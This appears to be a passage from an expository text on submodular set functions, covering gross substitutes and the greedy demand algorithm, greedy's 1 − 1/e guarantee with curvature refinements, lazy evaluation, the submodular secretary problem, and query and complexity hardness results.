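The triplet condition is easier to read in terms of overlaps. The overlap of i and j is the value lost when they are combined, f(i | S) + f(j | S) − f({i, j} | S), which is never negative for a submodular function. Subtracting f(i | S) + f(j | S) + f(l | S) from both sides of the condition shows that the overlap of j and l is at least the smaller of the other two overlaps. The condition must hold whichever of the three elements is labeled i, so no pair can have a smaller overlap than both of the other pairs.

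For a uniform k-demand function, all three overlaps are equal because they depend only on the size of S. For a unit-demand function with values 9, 8 and 2 and S = ∅, the overlap of two elements is the value of the worse one. The overlaps are therefore 8, 2 and 2, and the lowest appears twice, as the condition requires.

Sums of matroid rank functions, like sums of unit-demand functions, can violate the condition. In an example by Paes Leme, a weighted sum of three matroid rank functions gives each element a value of 6, the three pairs values of 9, 10 and 11, and the full set a value of 12. The pairs have overlaps of 3, 2 and 1, so the pair with overlap 1 violates the condition.

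### The greedy demand algorithm

For gross substitutes functions, a simple procedure answers demand queries using only value queries:

1. Start with the empty set S.
2. For each element i outside S, compute its net gain f(i | S) − pᵢ.
3. If no element is left, or no net gain is positive, stop and return S.
4. Otherwise, add an element with the largest net gain to S and go back to step 2.

With the four drivers, the net gains in the first round are 7, 5, 4 and −2, so the algorithm selects the driver who charges 3. In the second round it selects the driver who charges 5. A third driver would add nothing to the reward but would cost money, so the algorithm stops with a surplus of 12. It makes at most n(n + 1)/2 value queries for n elements. With 30 elements, that is at most 465 queries, whereas checking every subset would take more than a billion.

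A function satisfies gross substitutes if and only if this algorithm returns a best purchase at every set of prices. Paes Leme derives this result from work by Dress and Terhalle. The algorithm succeeds for these functions because it holds a best set of its current size after each step and stops at the right size.

*Best set of each size.* Suppose the algorithm holds S and is about to add i. Take a best set of some larger size that contains S, and let T be its remaining elements. If T does not contain i, an extension of the triplet condition to larger sets says that for some j in T,

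f(i | S) + f(T | S) ≤ f(j | S) + f((T ∪ {i}) \ {j} | S),

where the last set is T with i in place of j. The same inequality holds after subtracting prices, because the same prices appear on both sides. The algorithm chose i, so the net gain of i is at least that of j. Replacing j by i therefore loses nothing. Some best set of that size contains S and i, and the argument can continue from there.

The algorithm can stop once the best net gain is no longer positive. By diminishing returns, the element it adds in one round would have had at least as large a net gain in the round before. The algorithm chose a different element in that earlier round, so the chosen element's net gain was at least as large. Net gains therefore never rise from one round to the next, and no larger set can do better once they stop being positive.

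Stopping early requires diminishing returns. In the two-key lock, the first key adds no reward, so if each key costs 0.3, the algorithm stops with the empty set, even though both keys together would leave a surplus of 0.4. The lock's reward function is one of the ultra functions, which have the exchange property but need not be submodular. For ultra functions, Feldman gives a variant of the algorithm that adds all n elements one by one and returns the best set it held along the way. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani note that a monotone function is gross substitutes exactly when it is both ultra and submodular.

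With a weighted matroid rank function, a buyer never needs more than an independent set, in which each element adds exactly its weight. The demand algorithm therefore amounts to Edmonds's original greedy method with each element's price subtracted from its weight. Since that method works for any weights, weighted matroid rank functions satisfy gross substitutes, and so do uniform and general k-demand functions.

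### A submodular function for which greedy fails

The bag that holds a weight of 2 gives an example of a submodular function that does not satisfy gross substitutes. Let f(S) be the smaller of 2 and the total weight of S, where a weighs 2 and b and c weigh 1 each. This is an additive function with a cap, so it is monotone and submodular. Suppose a costs 1 and b and c cost 0.4 each:

| Set | Value | Price | Net value |
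|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| {b} or {c} | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, b} or {a, c} | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| {b, c} | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| {a, b, c} | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The greedy algorithm takes a, which has the largest net gain, 1.0. After that, b and c add nothing, so it stops with a net value of 1.0. The best purchase is {b, c}, with a net value of 1.2. The algorithm cannot reach it because it never removes an element.

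This is the function from the facility-location example with two users, where a serves both users and b and c serve one each. As shown there, it violates the price definition of gross substitutes. It also violates the triplet condition, because b and c have an overlap of 0, which is smaller than the overlap of 1 in each of the other two pairs.

Letting the algorithm undo choices does not always help. A local search starts from any set and adds, removes or swaps single elements as long as this improves the net value. Gul and Stacchetti showed that local search finds a best purchase from every starting set and at all prices exactly when the function satisfies gross substitutes. In this example, the search gets stuck at {a} because every single change lowers the net value, and reaching {b, c} requires removing one element and adding two.

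Greedy loses only a sixth in this example, but with more elements it can lose almost everything. Suppose the total weight is capped at 1, one large element weighs 1 and costs 0.98, and 100 small elements weigh 0.01 each and cost nothing. The large element has a net gain of 0.02 and each small one has 0.01, so greedy takes the large element first. This reaches the cap, so greedy stops with a net gain of 0.02, whereas taking all the small elements instead would give 1.

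A capped total can fail gross substitutes only if its weights are unequal. If all weights are equal, a capped total is a concave function of |S|, and every monotone concave function of |S| satisfies gross substitutes. Uniform k-demand rewards avoid this failure because their limit applies to the number of elements.

### The ladder of classes

Two classes broader than submodular functions are also common. A function is XOS if it is the maximum of several non-negative additive functions. It is subadditive if f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T) for all sets S and T, so joining two groups never creates extra value. *Optimization with Demand Oracles* (2011) states that every monotone submodular function is XOS and every XOS function is subadditive, but neither converse is true.

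Every normalised monotone submodular function f is XOS, meaning that it is a maximum of additive functions. Each ordering of the elements defines an additive function that gives each element the value it adds to those before it. The total for any set T is at most f(T), because each element adds at least as much when only the earlier elements of T come before it. The total is exactly f(T) when T comes first in the order, so the maximum over all orders is f. XOS functions are also subadditive, because the additive function whose total for S ∪ T is f(S ∪ T) gives S at most f(S) and T at most f(T).

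For identical items, *Two-Price Equilibrium* (2021) gives simple tests for these classes. A function is XOS if the value per item never rises as items are added. Suppose one item is worth 3, two are worth 4 and three are worth 6. The values per item are 3, 2 and 2, so the function is XOS, but it is not submodular because the third item adds more than the second. Lehmann and colleagues' example with values of 2, 3 and 5 is subadditive but not XOS, because the value per item rises from 1.5 for two items to about 1.67 for three.

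The classes form a ladder, in which each class contains those above it, except that weighted matroid rank and OXS functions are side by side:

| Class | What defines it | A member outside the narrower classes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | fixed values add up | |
| Weighted matroid rank | heaviest independent subset | number of firms represented, up to two |
| OXS | best matching of elements to slots | the matching of x, y and z to slots A, B and C |
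| Gross substitutes | the triplet condition and submodularity | Lehmann and colleagues' four elements worth 10 each |
| Submodular | marginal values never rise | total weight, capped at 2 |
| XOS | largest of several additive functions | 3, 4 and 6 for identical items |
| Subadditive | a union is worth at most the sum of its parts | 2, 3 and 5 for identical items |

Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani state that neither OXS nor the class of matroid-based functions contains the other, and small examples confirm this. In the matching of x, y and z to slots, x is worth 9, y is worth 8 and both together are worth 16. A weighted matroid rank function would make the pair worth 17 if it is independent and 9 if it is not. *On the (in)-approximability of Bayesian Revenue Maximization for a Combinatorial Buyer* (2020), however, lists OXS below matroid-based functions in an order of strictly increasing generality.

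Some matroid rank functions are not OXS. Suppose there are six people, two from each of three firms, and a group is worth the number of firms represented in it, up to a maximum of 2. If slots could represent this function, each person would have a weight of 1 at some slot, because each is worth 1 alone. Two people from the same firm are also worth only 1 together, so both must have weight 1 at the same slot and at no other. People from different firms are worth 2 together, so each firm needs its own slot. One person from each firm would then be worth 3, but the function gives 2.

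Uniform k-demand functions are both weighted rank functions of a uniform matroid and OXS functions with k slots, each of which gives every element a weight of v. Unit-demand functions also belong to both classes, with a single slot. Both therefore satisfy gross substitutes and every weaker condition in the hierarchy. Neither kind contains the other, since unit-demand functions allow unequal values and uniform k-demand functions allow more than one element to count.

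Hatfield and Milgrom proposed extending the slot construction by starting with an OXS function on a larger collection, assuming that the agent already owns some of the elements, and measuring how much the others add. Ostrovsky and Paes Leme (2015), in *Gross substitutes and endowed assignment valuations*, proved that some gross substitutes functions cannot be built even this way.

Adding weights to a matroid rank reward function can make the best contract harder to compute. In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) study how to pay small teams whose members each choose among several actions. They give an efficient algorithm that finds the best contract for unweighted matroid rank rewards. With weights, there is no deterministic PTAS even for two agents, unless P = NP.

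## Choosing k elements with the greedy algorithm

When elements have prices, the greedy algorithm can miss almost all of the best possible surplus for some submodular rewards. It does much better when elements are free and only their number is limited. The problem is then to choose a set S of at most k of the n elements that maximises f(S), where f is normalised, monotone and submodular.

Adding elements never lowers f, so some best set has exactly k elements. Checking every set of k elements is rarely practical, since there are about 3.5 · 10¹⁸ ways to choose 20 sensor sites out of 80. The greedy algorithm starts with the empty set and, in each of k rounds, adds an element with the largest marginal value. Choosing 20 of the 80 sites this way takes 80 value queries in the first round, 79 in the second and 1,410 in all. For the three sensors and k = 2, the algorithm picks a and then c, and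 these form the best pair.

### Proof of the guarantee

Let O = {o₁, …, oₖ} be a best set of k elements. Let S be the set the greedy algorithm has chosen after some number of rounds, and let i be the element it adds next.

1. f(O) ≤ f(O ∪ S), because f is monotone.
2. f(O ∪ S) = f(S) + f(o₁ | S) + f(o₂ | S ∪ {o₁}) + … + f(oₖ | S ∪ {o₁, …, oₖ₋₁}), which adds the elements of O to S one at a time.
3. The right side of line 2 is at most f(S) + f(o₁ | S) + f(o₂ | S) + … + f(oₖ | S), because f is submodular.
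4. The sum in line 3 is at most f(S) + k · f(i | S), because no element adds more to S than i does.

Together these lines give f(i | S) ≥ (f(O) − f(S))/k. Each round therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap between the greedy value and the best value. The gap starts at f(O), so after k rounds it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · f(O), and the greedy set Sₖ satisfies

f(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · f(O).

Since 1 − x is less than e^(−x) for every positive x, (1 − 1/k)^k is less than 1/e, so the guarantee is always above 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

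| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share | 1 | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.634 |

The argument comes from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. It also applies when the greedy algorithm chooses more than k elements. After 2k rounds the greedy set is worth at least 86% as much as the best set of size k, and after 5k rounds at least 99%.

Line 1 can fail if f is not monotone. Suppose one of eleven people, x, makes everyone else's work worthless. A group's value is 2 if it contains x, and otherwise its value is the number of members. This function is submodular. If k = 10, greedy takes x first and stays at a value of 2, while the other ten people together are worth 10. Line 1 fails here because adding x to those ten lowers their value to 2.

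Line 3 depends on diminishing returns, which the two-key lock lacks. Suppose the lock is on a box worth 100, and two coins are worth 1 each. If k = 2, the greedy algorithm takes the coins, because one key alone is worth nothing, and it gets 2 instead of 100. The submodularity ratio measures how far a function is from satisfying line 3. It comes up again with teams of language models.

### Cases where greedy does no better

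For k = 2, three sets of points are enough to show that the guarantee of 3/4 is exact. Let f count the points that the chosen sets cover:

- A = {1, 2, 3, 4}
- B = {5, 6, 7, 8}
- C = {1, 2, 5, 6}

All three sets cover four points, so the first choice is a tie. If greedy takes C, then A and B each add only two points, and greedy ends with 6. The best pair, A and B, covers all 8. Greedy's gap to this optimum falls from 8 to 4 and then to 2, so each round closes half of it, which is the minimum the proof guarantees. The example also works without a tie. If C covers a ninth point of very small weight, greedy has to choose C first, and the ratio of greedy's value to the optimum is only slightly above 3/4.

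An example for k = 3 starts with three disjoint sets of nine points each. A fourth set contains three points from each of them, and a fifth contains two further points from each. If ties are broken in favor of the fourth and fifth sets, greedy takes the fourth set for 9 points, the fifth for 6, and one of the original sets for its remaining 4. It covers 19 of the 27 points, or 0.704. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2019) note in *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* that the bound is tight for every k. The next section explains why no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for all k.

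Choosing several elements at a time improves the guarantee but takes more computation. If greedy adds the best batch of b elements in each round, and b divides k, then it needs k/b rounds, and k/b replaces k in the formula. For k = 4, adding two pairs guarantees 0.75, compared with 0.684 for single elements. But with 80 sites, the first round must compare 3,160 pairs.

### Total curvature

In practice greedy often does much better than 63%. One explanation is that many functions are closer to additive than the worst case. Conforti and Cornuéjols measured this distance in *Submodular set functions, matroids and the greedy algorithm* (1984). The total curvature c of a monotone submodular function is the largest share of its own value that any element loses when all the others are already present:

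c = 1 − min f(i | U ∖ {i}) / f({i}),

where the minimum runs over all elements i with f({i}) > 0, and U ∖ {i} is the whole collection without i. An additive function has c = 0. If some element adds nothing to the rest, then c = 1. Computing c takes 2n + 1 value queries: one for each element alone, one for each set that leaves out a single element, and one for U.

For a function with curvature c, greedy guarantees a share of

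(1/c) · (1 − (1 − c/k)^k) > (1 − e^(−c))/c.

| Curvature c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − e^(−c))/c | 0.632 | 0.787 | 0.952 | near 1 |

Curvature strengthens line 1 of the proof. Suppose S and O have no element in common. Each element of S still adds at least a fraction 1 − c of its own value when O is present, so f(O ∪ S) is at least f(O) + (1 − c) · f(S), whereas monotonicity alone gives f(O). The next element therefore adds at least (f(O) − c · f(S))/k, and applying this bound k times gives the formula. The case where S and O overlap takes more work.

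A more elaborate algorithm has a slightly better guarantee than greedy. Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward, in *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013), raised the guarantee to 1 − c/e, up to an arbitrarily small error. This is 0.816 at c = 0.5 and equals greedy's 1 − 1/e at c = 1.

Curvature can also exceed 1 if the definition allows for functions that are not monotone. Chen and Kuhnle (2026), in *Curvature Beyond Positivity*, compare O only with the sets A that the algorithm actually holds on its way. Their greedy curvature is the smallest number c for which

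f(O ∪ A) − f(O) ≥ (1 − c) · f(A ∖ O)

holds for all these sets, where A ∖ O is the part of A outside O. Their algorithm is greedy with a pruning step, which drops any element that no longer adds value to the rest of the set. If c is at least 1, it guarantees a share of (1 − e^(−c))/c, even for functions with negative values, such as a benefit minus a cost. In the example with person x, adding x to the best group lowers its value by 8, which is four times what x is worth alone. This gives c = 5 and a guarantee of 19.9%, and greedy in fact reaches 20%. For graph cuts, where c is at most 2, the guarantee is 0.432. Above about 2.2 it drops below 0.401, which is the best ratio known to hold for every non-negative submodular function.

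### What curvature misses

A unit-demand function with at least two elements of positive value has curvature 1, because an element that is not the best adds nothing to the value of the others. The formula therefore guarantees only 63% of the optimal value, but the greedy algorithm reaches the optimal value in the first round because it picks the best element first.

For a uniform k-demand reward, let m be the number of elements that the reward can use, since k already denotes the number we choose. Then f(S) = v · min(|S|, m). If m is less than n, the last of the n elements adds nothing, so the curvature is again 1. But all sets of the same size have the same value, so the greedy algorithm always chooses an optimal set.

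In the sensor example, the curvature is 1 only because of b, which adds nothing once a and c are chosen. Without b, the two remaining sensors have no room in common, so the curvature is 0. Adding a single redundant element can therefore lower the guarantee from 100% to 63%, even though greedy with k = 2 chooses the same sensors with or without b.

These examples point to two weaknesses. The first is that curvature depends on what elements add to the whole collection, while greedy never holds more than k elements. Liu and colleagues consider a task that succeeds if at least one of the assigned agents succeeds. Four agents have independent chances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. When the other three are present, the weakest agent adds only 0.008 times the value it has alone, so the curvature c is 0.992, and greedy is guaranteed 0.752 of the best value for two agents. Partial curvature, which considers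 only groups of up to two agents, is 0.9 here and raises the guarantee to 0.775. This higher guarantee holds only if the function's values on small groups can be suitably extended to larger groups, as they can here. Both guarantees are below what greedy achieves in this example, since it picks the two strongest agents, which are the best pair.

The second weakness is that curvature measures distance from additive functions, but greedy is exact on a much larger class. For a gross substitutes function, the greedy demand algorithm has a best set of its current size after every round, so at zero prices it solves the problem exactly for every k. *A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* (Soma and Yoshida, 2017) gives the example f(S) = √|S|. With 100 elements, the last one adds about 0.05, so c is about 0.95 and the guarantee is about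 65%, but every set of k elements is optimal. *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (2022) makes the same point with a simple function that has curvature 1 but is easy to maximise exactly.

Soma and Yoshida therefore measure the distance from gross substitutes functions, which they call M♮-concave. They write f as g + h, where g is monotone and submodular and h is M♮-concave. Let γ be the largest share of f(S) that comes from g, over all sets S. Their algorithm, which extends a method called continuous greedy, guarantees a fraction 1 − γ/e of the best possible value, up to an arbitrarily small error. For unit-demand and uniform k-demand rewards one can take h = f, so γ = 0 and the loss of γ/e disappears. If h is the additive function that gives each element the value it adds to all the others, then γ is at most the ordinary curvature. However, the algorithm has to query g and h separately,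 and a good split may be hard to find even when f has a short description.

Rajaraman and Vaze (2018), in *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint*, define the discriminant d as the smallest ratio, over the relevant rounds, of the chosen element's marginal value to that of the best alternative. When the allowed groups are the independent sets of a matroid, greedy achieves at least a fraction 1/(1/d + c) of the optimum, capped at 1, where c is the curvature. If each choice adds at least ten times as much as the next best, greedy is within 10% of the optimum even at curvature 1. But this guarantee does not explain the unit-demand case in general. With values of 9, 8 and 2 and k = 2, the first choice gives a ratio of only 9/8, so the guarantee is at most 53%, below the 75% that holds for every monotone submodular function at k = 2.

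### Lazy evaluation

Most of greedy's queries go to elements that it does not choose. Michel Minoux showed in 1978 how to skip many of them:

1. In the first round, query every element alone, store the values and add the best element.
2. In each later round, take the element with the largest stored value and replace that value with its current marginal value.
3. If the new value is still at least as large as every other stored value, add the element and start the next round. Otherwise go back to step 2.

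The method works because, with diminishing returns, an element cannot add more now than its stored value, which is what it added to an earlier, smaller greedy set. If an up-to-date value is at least as large as every other stored value, no other element can beat it. Suppose the stored values are 60, 50, 20 and 10, and a new query shows that the 60 has fallen to 55. The algorithm can choose that element after one query instead of four. It makes the same choices as ordinary greedy, apart from ties, so it has the same guarantee.

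Without diminishing returns, a stored value may be too low. In the earlier example, a key to the box has a stored value of 0 but adds 100 once the other key is present. Chen and Kuhnle point out a related problem with pruning. When the algorithm drops an element from the set, marginal values can rise, so it has to check the stored values again.

The speed-up from lazy evaluation depends on the function. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) explains that lazy evaluation helps because the elements often stay in the same order as their marginal values fall. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) reports speed-ups of roughly 4 to 40 times on two sensor problems, for a version of greedy that observes the result of each choice before making the next. *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* (2022) notes that lazy evaluation does not improve the worst case. In the facility-location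 table with four customers and five sites, choosing three sites lazily takes 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 queries, as many as ordinary greedy. Greedy chooses site 4 first, which serves most customers so well that every other site's marginal value drops sharply and its stored value needs updating.

Random sampling reduces the number of queries even in the worst case. In each round, stochastic greedy evaluates only a random sample of about (n/k) · ln(1/ε) elements and adds the best of them. Alexanderian gives the algorithm's guarantee as 1 − 1/e − ε on average. With n = 10,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, each sample has 461 elements, so the algorithm makes about 46,000 queries in total, compared with about 995,000 for ordinary greedy.

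### Elements that arrive in random order

The greedy algorithm can compare all the elements before choosing any. In the submodular secretary problem, the n elements instead arrive one at a time in random order, and an online algorithm must accept or reject each one immediately and permanently. The online algorithm takes n and k as input, can accept at most k elements, and can query f only on sets of elements that have already arrived. Its competitive ratio is the worst case, over all functions f, of the expected value of the accepted set divided by the highest value of any k elements.

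With k = 1 this is the classical secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and can hire only one. The best strategy is to reject about the first 37% (1/e) of them, then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. This strategy hires the best candidate with probability close to 1/e.

For larger k, the best ratio for monotone submodular functions was unknown until November 2026. *The Submodular Secretary Problem* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proved that this ratio approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows and is lowest at k = 1, where it is 1/e. The best earlier algorithm had a limiting ratio of 1/e and needed exponentially many queries, while the best efficient one reached 0.275. Agrawal, Shadravan and Stein had come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e, but only by letting the algorithm keep a shortlist and make its final choice at the end. The new algorithm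 needs no shortlist and makes at most 4n + 1 value queries.

The algorithm sets a price and accepts elements whose marginal value is above it. Each element gets a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The algorithm rejects everything that arrives before time 1/k and records M, the largest value of any single element among them. The price starts far below M. Each acceptance raises it by a fixed factor, and between acceptances it falls at a steady rate. The rises and falls roughly cancel when the algorithm accepts k elements per unit of time, which spreads the k acceptances over the whole period. If an element worth more than M appears, the algorithm can accept it as long as its marginal value is positive, and then restarts the price from the new maximum.

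The analysis is a continuous version of the greedy proof. Let F(t) be the expected value of the accepted set at time t. In a short interval of length dt, each element of the best set O arrives with probability dt. By lines 1 to 3 of the greedy proof, the elements of O would together add at least f(O) − F(t) on average to the current set. If the algorithm accepted all of them as they arrived, F would grow at a rate of at least f(O) − F(t), which leads to

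F(t) ≥ (1 − e^(−t)) · f(O),

or 1 − 1/e of the optimum at time 1.

When the current threshold is θ, the algorithm rejects elements of O that would add less than θ, which loses at most kθ of reward per unit of time. It also accepts about k elements per unit of time, and each adds at least θ, so their contributions cover the loss. Another difficulty is that each element of O arrives only once, so the algorithm may already have accepted or rejected it by time t. The proof handles this by comparing each run with one in which that element is missing, and then inserting the element at a random time.

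The full algorithm also accepts some elements only with a certain probability, which is e^(−τ) if the element would have passed the price test for a total time τ before it arrived. The probability that the algorithm has accepted a given element by time t is then at most 1 − e^(−t). This step is unnecessary for monotone functions, but it matters for other functions, where an accepted element can reduce the value of the rest. The same algorithm achieves a limiting ratio of 1/e for all non-negative submodular functions. Abdi and colleagues improve this by 3.5 · 10⁻⁶ with a second algorithm, and prove that no algorithm can exceed 0.497053 when k is large.

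The simple version of the proof gives a guarantee only when k is around ten million or more. For smaller k, Abdi and colleagues use other algorithms, which guarantee more than 0.3696 for every k ≥ 2 and more than 1/2 for every k ≥ 98.

To show that no algorithm can do better than 1 − 1/e in the limit, they build a coverage function from many families of k elements. Each element covers 1/k of the points, and elements of the same family do not overlap, so a complete family covers every point. Elements from different families overlap as if they were independent, so k elements from k different families cover only a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the points. For k = 2, the sets A and B from the tight example form a family, and C belongs to a different one.

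Only a small random selection of the possible elements is present. It almost always includes at least one complete family, which an algorithm given the whole selection in advance could choose. But when an element arrives, another member of its family is very unlikely to arrive later. An online algorithm therefore ends up with elements from different families, however much computing power it has.

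## Why some submodular problems resist every algorithm

The greedy algorithm guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the best value when choosing k elements. For large k, an algorithm that learns about the function only through value queries needs exponentially many of them to improve on this guarantee by any fixed margin. This is because a submodular function can have valuable sets that a polynomial number of queries will almost certainly miss.

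### One secret set

Under the uniform k-demand reward min(|S|, k), each element adds 1 until there are k. We can modify this reward by choosing a secret set R of exactly k elements and lowering its value from k to k − 1/2, leaving all other values unchanged.

The new function f is still monotone. Removing an element from R leaves a set worth k − 1, and adding an element to R gives a set worth k, so the value of R lies between the two.

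The function is also still submodular. The pairwise test requires

f(S ∪ {i}) + f(S ∪ {j}) ≥ f(S ∪ {i, j}) + f(S).

Lowering the value of R can violate this only if R is one of the sets on the left, say S ∪ {i}. Then S has k − 1 elements, the left side is (k − 1/2) + k, and the right side is k + (k − 1). The left side is still larger by 1/2.

If n = 40 and k = 20, there are 137,846,528,820 candidates for R. Suppose that R is equally likely to be any of them and a deterministic algorithm makes a million value queries. Each query may depend on earlier answers, but until the algorithm queries R, the answer for every set S it queries is min(|S|, 20), whichever set R is. The algorithm therefore works through a fixed list of a million sets until it reaches R. The chance that R is on that list is about 1 in 138,000.

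No efficient algorithm can reliably find the least valuable group of 20. If we already know that a function is uniform k-demand, we can learn it with two value queries, but confirming that it is uniform k-demand can require querying every set of size k.

*A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* (2026) applies this argument to algorithms that assign scores to items. It fixes an algorithm's run on a baseline function, then adds up each query's chance of exposing the difference between that function and the true one. This proves that computing good enough scores for subadditive valuations can take exponentially many queries, even if the algorithm can also make demand queries.

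### Yao's principle

Yao's principle extends the argument to randomised algorithms, which have no fixed list of queries because they choose some by chance. A randomised algorithm could flip all its coins before it starts and then run deterministically, so it is a random mixture of deterministic algorithms. If R is chosen at random, each algorithm in the mixture has a chance of at most about 1 in 138,000 of finding it, and so does the mixture. The mixture's chance is an average over all possible R, so there is at least one R that the randomised algorithm finds with a chance no higher than this.

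We can therefore bound what randomised algorithms guarantee in the worst case just by studying deterministic algorithms on random instances. Abdi and colleagues do this for elements that arrive one at a time. Their example has two elements, one worth K times as much as the other, and the two together are worth nothing. The algorithm must accept or reject the first element before it sees the second. The values come from a long list of powers of K, so the algorithm can almost never tell from the first value whether it is the larger or the smaller one. Either choice is wrong about half the time, and a wrong choice earns at most 1/K of the best value. For large K, no online algorithm can therefore guarantee much more than half of the optimum for non-monotone functions.

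### Hiding a valuable group

Lowering the value of R hardly affects maximisation. Every other set of 20 elements is worth 20, and R is worth 19.5, or 97.5% of the best value. The secret set has to be worth more than the others to make maximisation hard.

Raising the value of a single set R does not work. If R were worth k + 1/2, adding an element to it would lower the value to k. The pairwise test would also fail, because two elements of R would together add 2.5 to the other k − 2, although each alone would add only 1. More generally, if we split a valuable group in two under a normalised submodular function, at least one part has at least half the group's value. Sets that overlap a valuable group must therefore also gain value. A construction can hide the group only if this gain disappears for sets that overlap it about as much as a random set would.

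Suppose we split n = 2k elements at random into two secret groups, A and B, of k elements each. Let a be the fraction of A that a set S contains, and b the fraction of B. We start with the function a + b − ab. This is the coverage function from the end of the previous section with only two families, so elements overlap only if they belong to different groups. All of A is worth 1, but k elements drawn equally from A and B are worth only 3/4.

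Value queries would reveal these groups quickly. Two elements are worth 2/k together if they belong to the same group, and slightly less if they do not. To prevent this, write s = a + b and u = a − b. The function becomes s − s²/4 + u²/4. The number s depends only on the size of S, so only the last term reveals anything about the groups. Now choose a small tolerance d and use

f(S) = s − s²/4 + max(0, |u| − d)²/4.

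If |u| is at most d, the value depends only on the size of S. The function is still submodular, because adding one element never raises the marginal value of another. If the two elements are in the same group, the term −s²/4 lowers that marginal value by 1/(2k²), and the last term raises it by at most the same amount. If they are in different groups, neither term raises it. The function is also monotone, because its rate of increase in a or b is at least 1 − max(a, b), which is never negative.

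With a million elements, k = 500,000 and d = 0.02, sets of k elements have these values:

| Share of A in S | Share of B in S | f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.750 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.750 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.758 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.834 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.990 |

For any fixed set S, the chance that a random split makes |u| larger than 0.02 is less than 4 · 10⁻²². Even with a billion queries, an algorithm has less than one chance in a trillion of finding a set with |u| above 0.02. If it finds none, it learns nothing about the groups and almost certainly ends up with a value of 0.75, about 76% of the best possible value. As n grows, d can shrink towards zero, and the ratio approaches 3/4.

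### The query bound at 1 − 1/e

More groups lower the ratio further. Suppose there are m secret groups of k elements each, and the algorithm may again choose k elements. A complete group is worth 1. If the k elements come equally from all groups, they include 1/m of each group and are worth 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m. This value, which is the greedy guarantee with m in place of k, falls from 3/4 for two groups towards 1 − 1/e as m grows. A similar adjustment prevents value queries from revealing the groups.

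Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that no algorithm with a polynomial number of value queries can guarantee a fixed ratio above 1 − 1/e. This bound, like other query limits, relies on no unproved assumption. It applies only when k can grow with n, because for a fixed k, such as 3, an algorithm can query every set of k elements with a polynomial number of queries.

The greedy algorithm reaches this bound of 1 − 1/e when any k elements may form a group. If only the independent sets of a matroid are allowed, greedy guarantees only 1/2. For example, suppose a and b are in one category, c is in another, and a group may contain one element from each. Let a cover point 1, while b and c both cover point 2. If greedy takes b first, it can add only c and ends with one point, but a and c cover two. In *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint*, Feldman and Kuhnle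 (2026) recall that the gap between 1/2 and 1 − 1/e stayed open for about thirty years, until Calinescu and colleagues reached 1 − 1/e with the continuous greedy algorithm. This algorithm gradually raises each element's probability of being chosen and picks a set at the end.

### Coverage functions that an algorithm can read

An algorithm that is given the points each element covers could find the secret groups by checking which elements overlap, so the query bound does not apply to it.

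Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that even with such a list, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, unless P = NP. His proof turns a logical formula into a coverage function. If some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, then some k elements cover every point; otherwise, no k elements cover much more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of them. An algorithm with a better guarantee could therefore tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, which is NP-hard.

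Whether P = NP was still open in December 2026. A proof that P = NP would remove Feige's limit but not Nemhauser and Wolsey's.

| Limit | What the algorithm has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/e for k elements (Nemhauser and Wolsey) | value queries | none |
| 1 − 1/e for coverage functions (Feige) | the full description | P ≠ NP |
| 1/2 for non-monotone functions without a size limit (Vondrák) | value queries | none |
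| 3/4 for the same problem (Vondrák) | the full description | P ≠ NP |

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these limits depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfiable when each of its clauses involves at most three variables. The hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and many bounds on running times rely on it.

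In October 2026, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time as 2 to a power of order n · log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than n, but faster than n^(1 − ε) for any fixed ε > 0. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design bring no gain on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

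According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation also gives subexponential algorithms for k-Set Cover, a set cover problem in which no set has more than k members. This does not conflict with Feige's result, since a subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than a polynomial one.

Many bounds that relied on the hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It states that satisfiability takes more than 2^(L^(1 − ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for every ε > 0. Under this hypothesis, if a polynomial-time translation turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of another problem with size about s^b, no algorithm can solve that problem in 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps on instances of size L. Feige's proof is a translation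 of this kind, so beating 1 − 1/e by a fixed margin would still take time exponential in some power of the input size.

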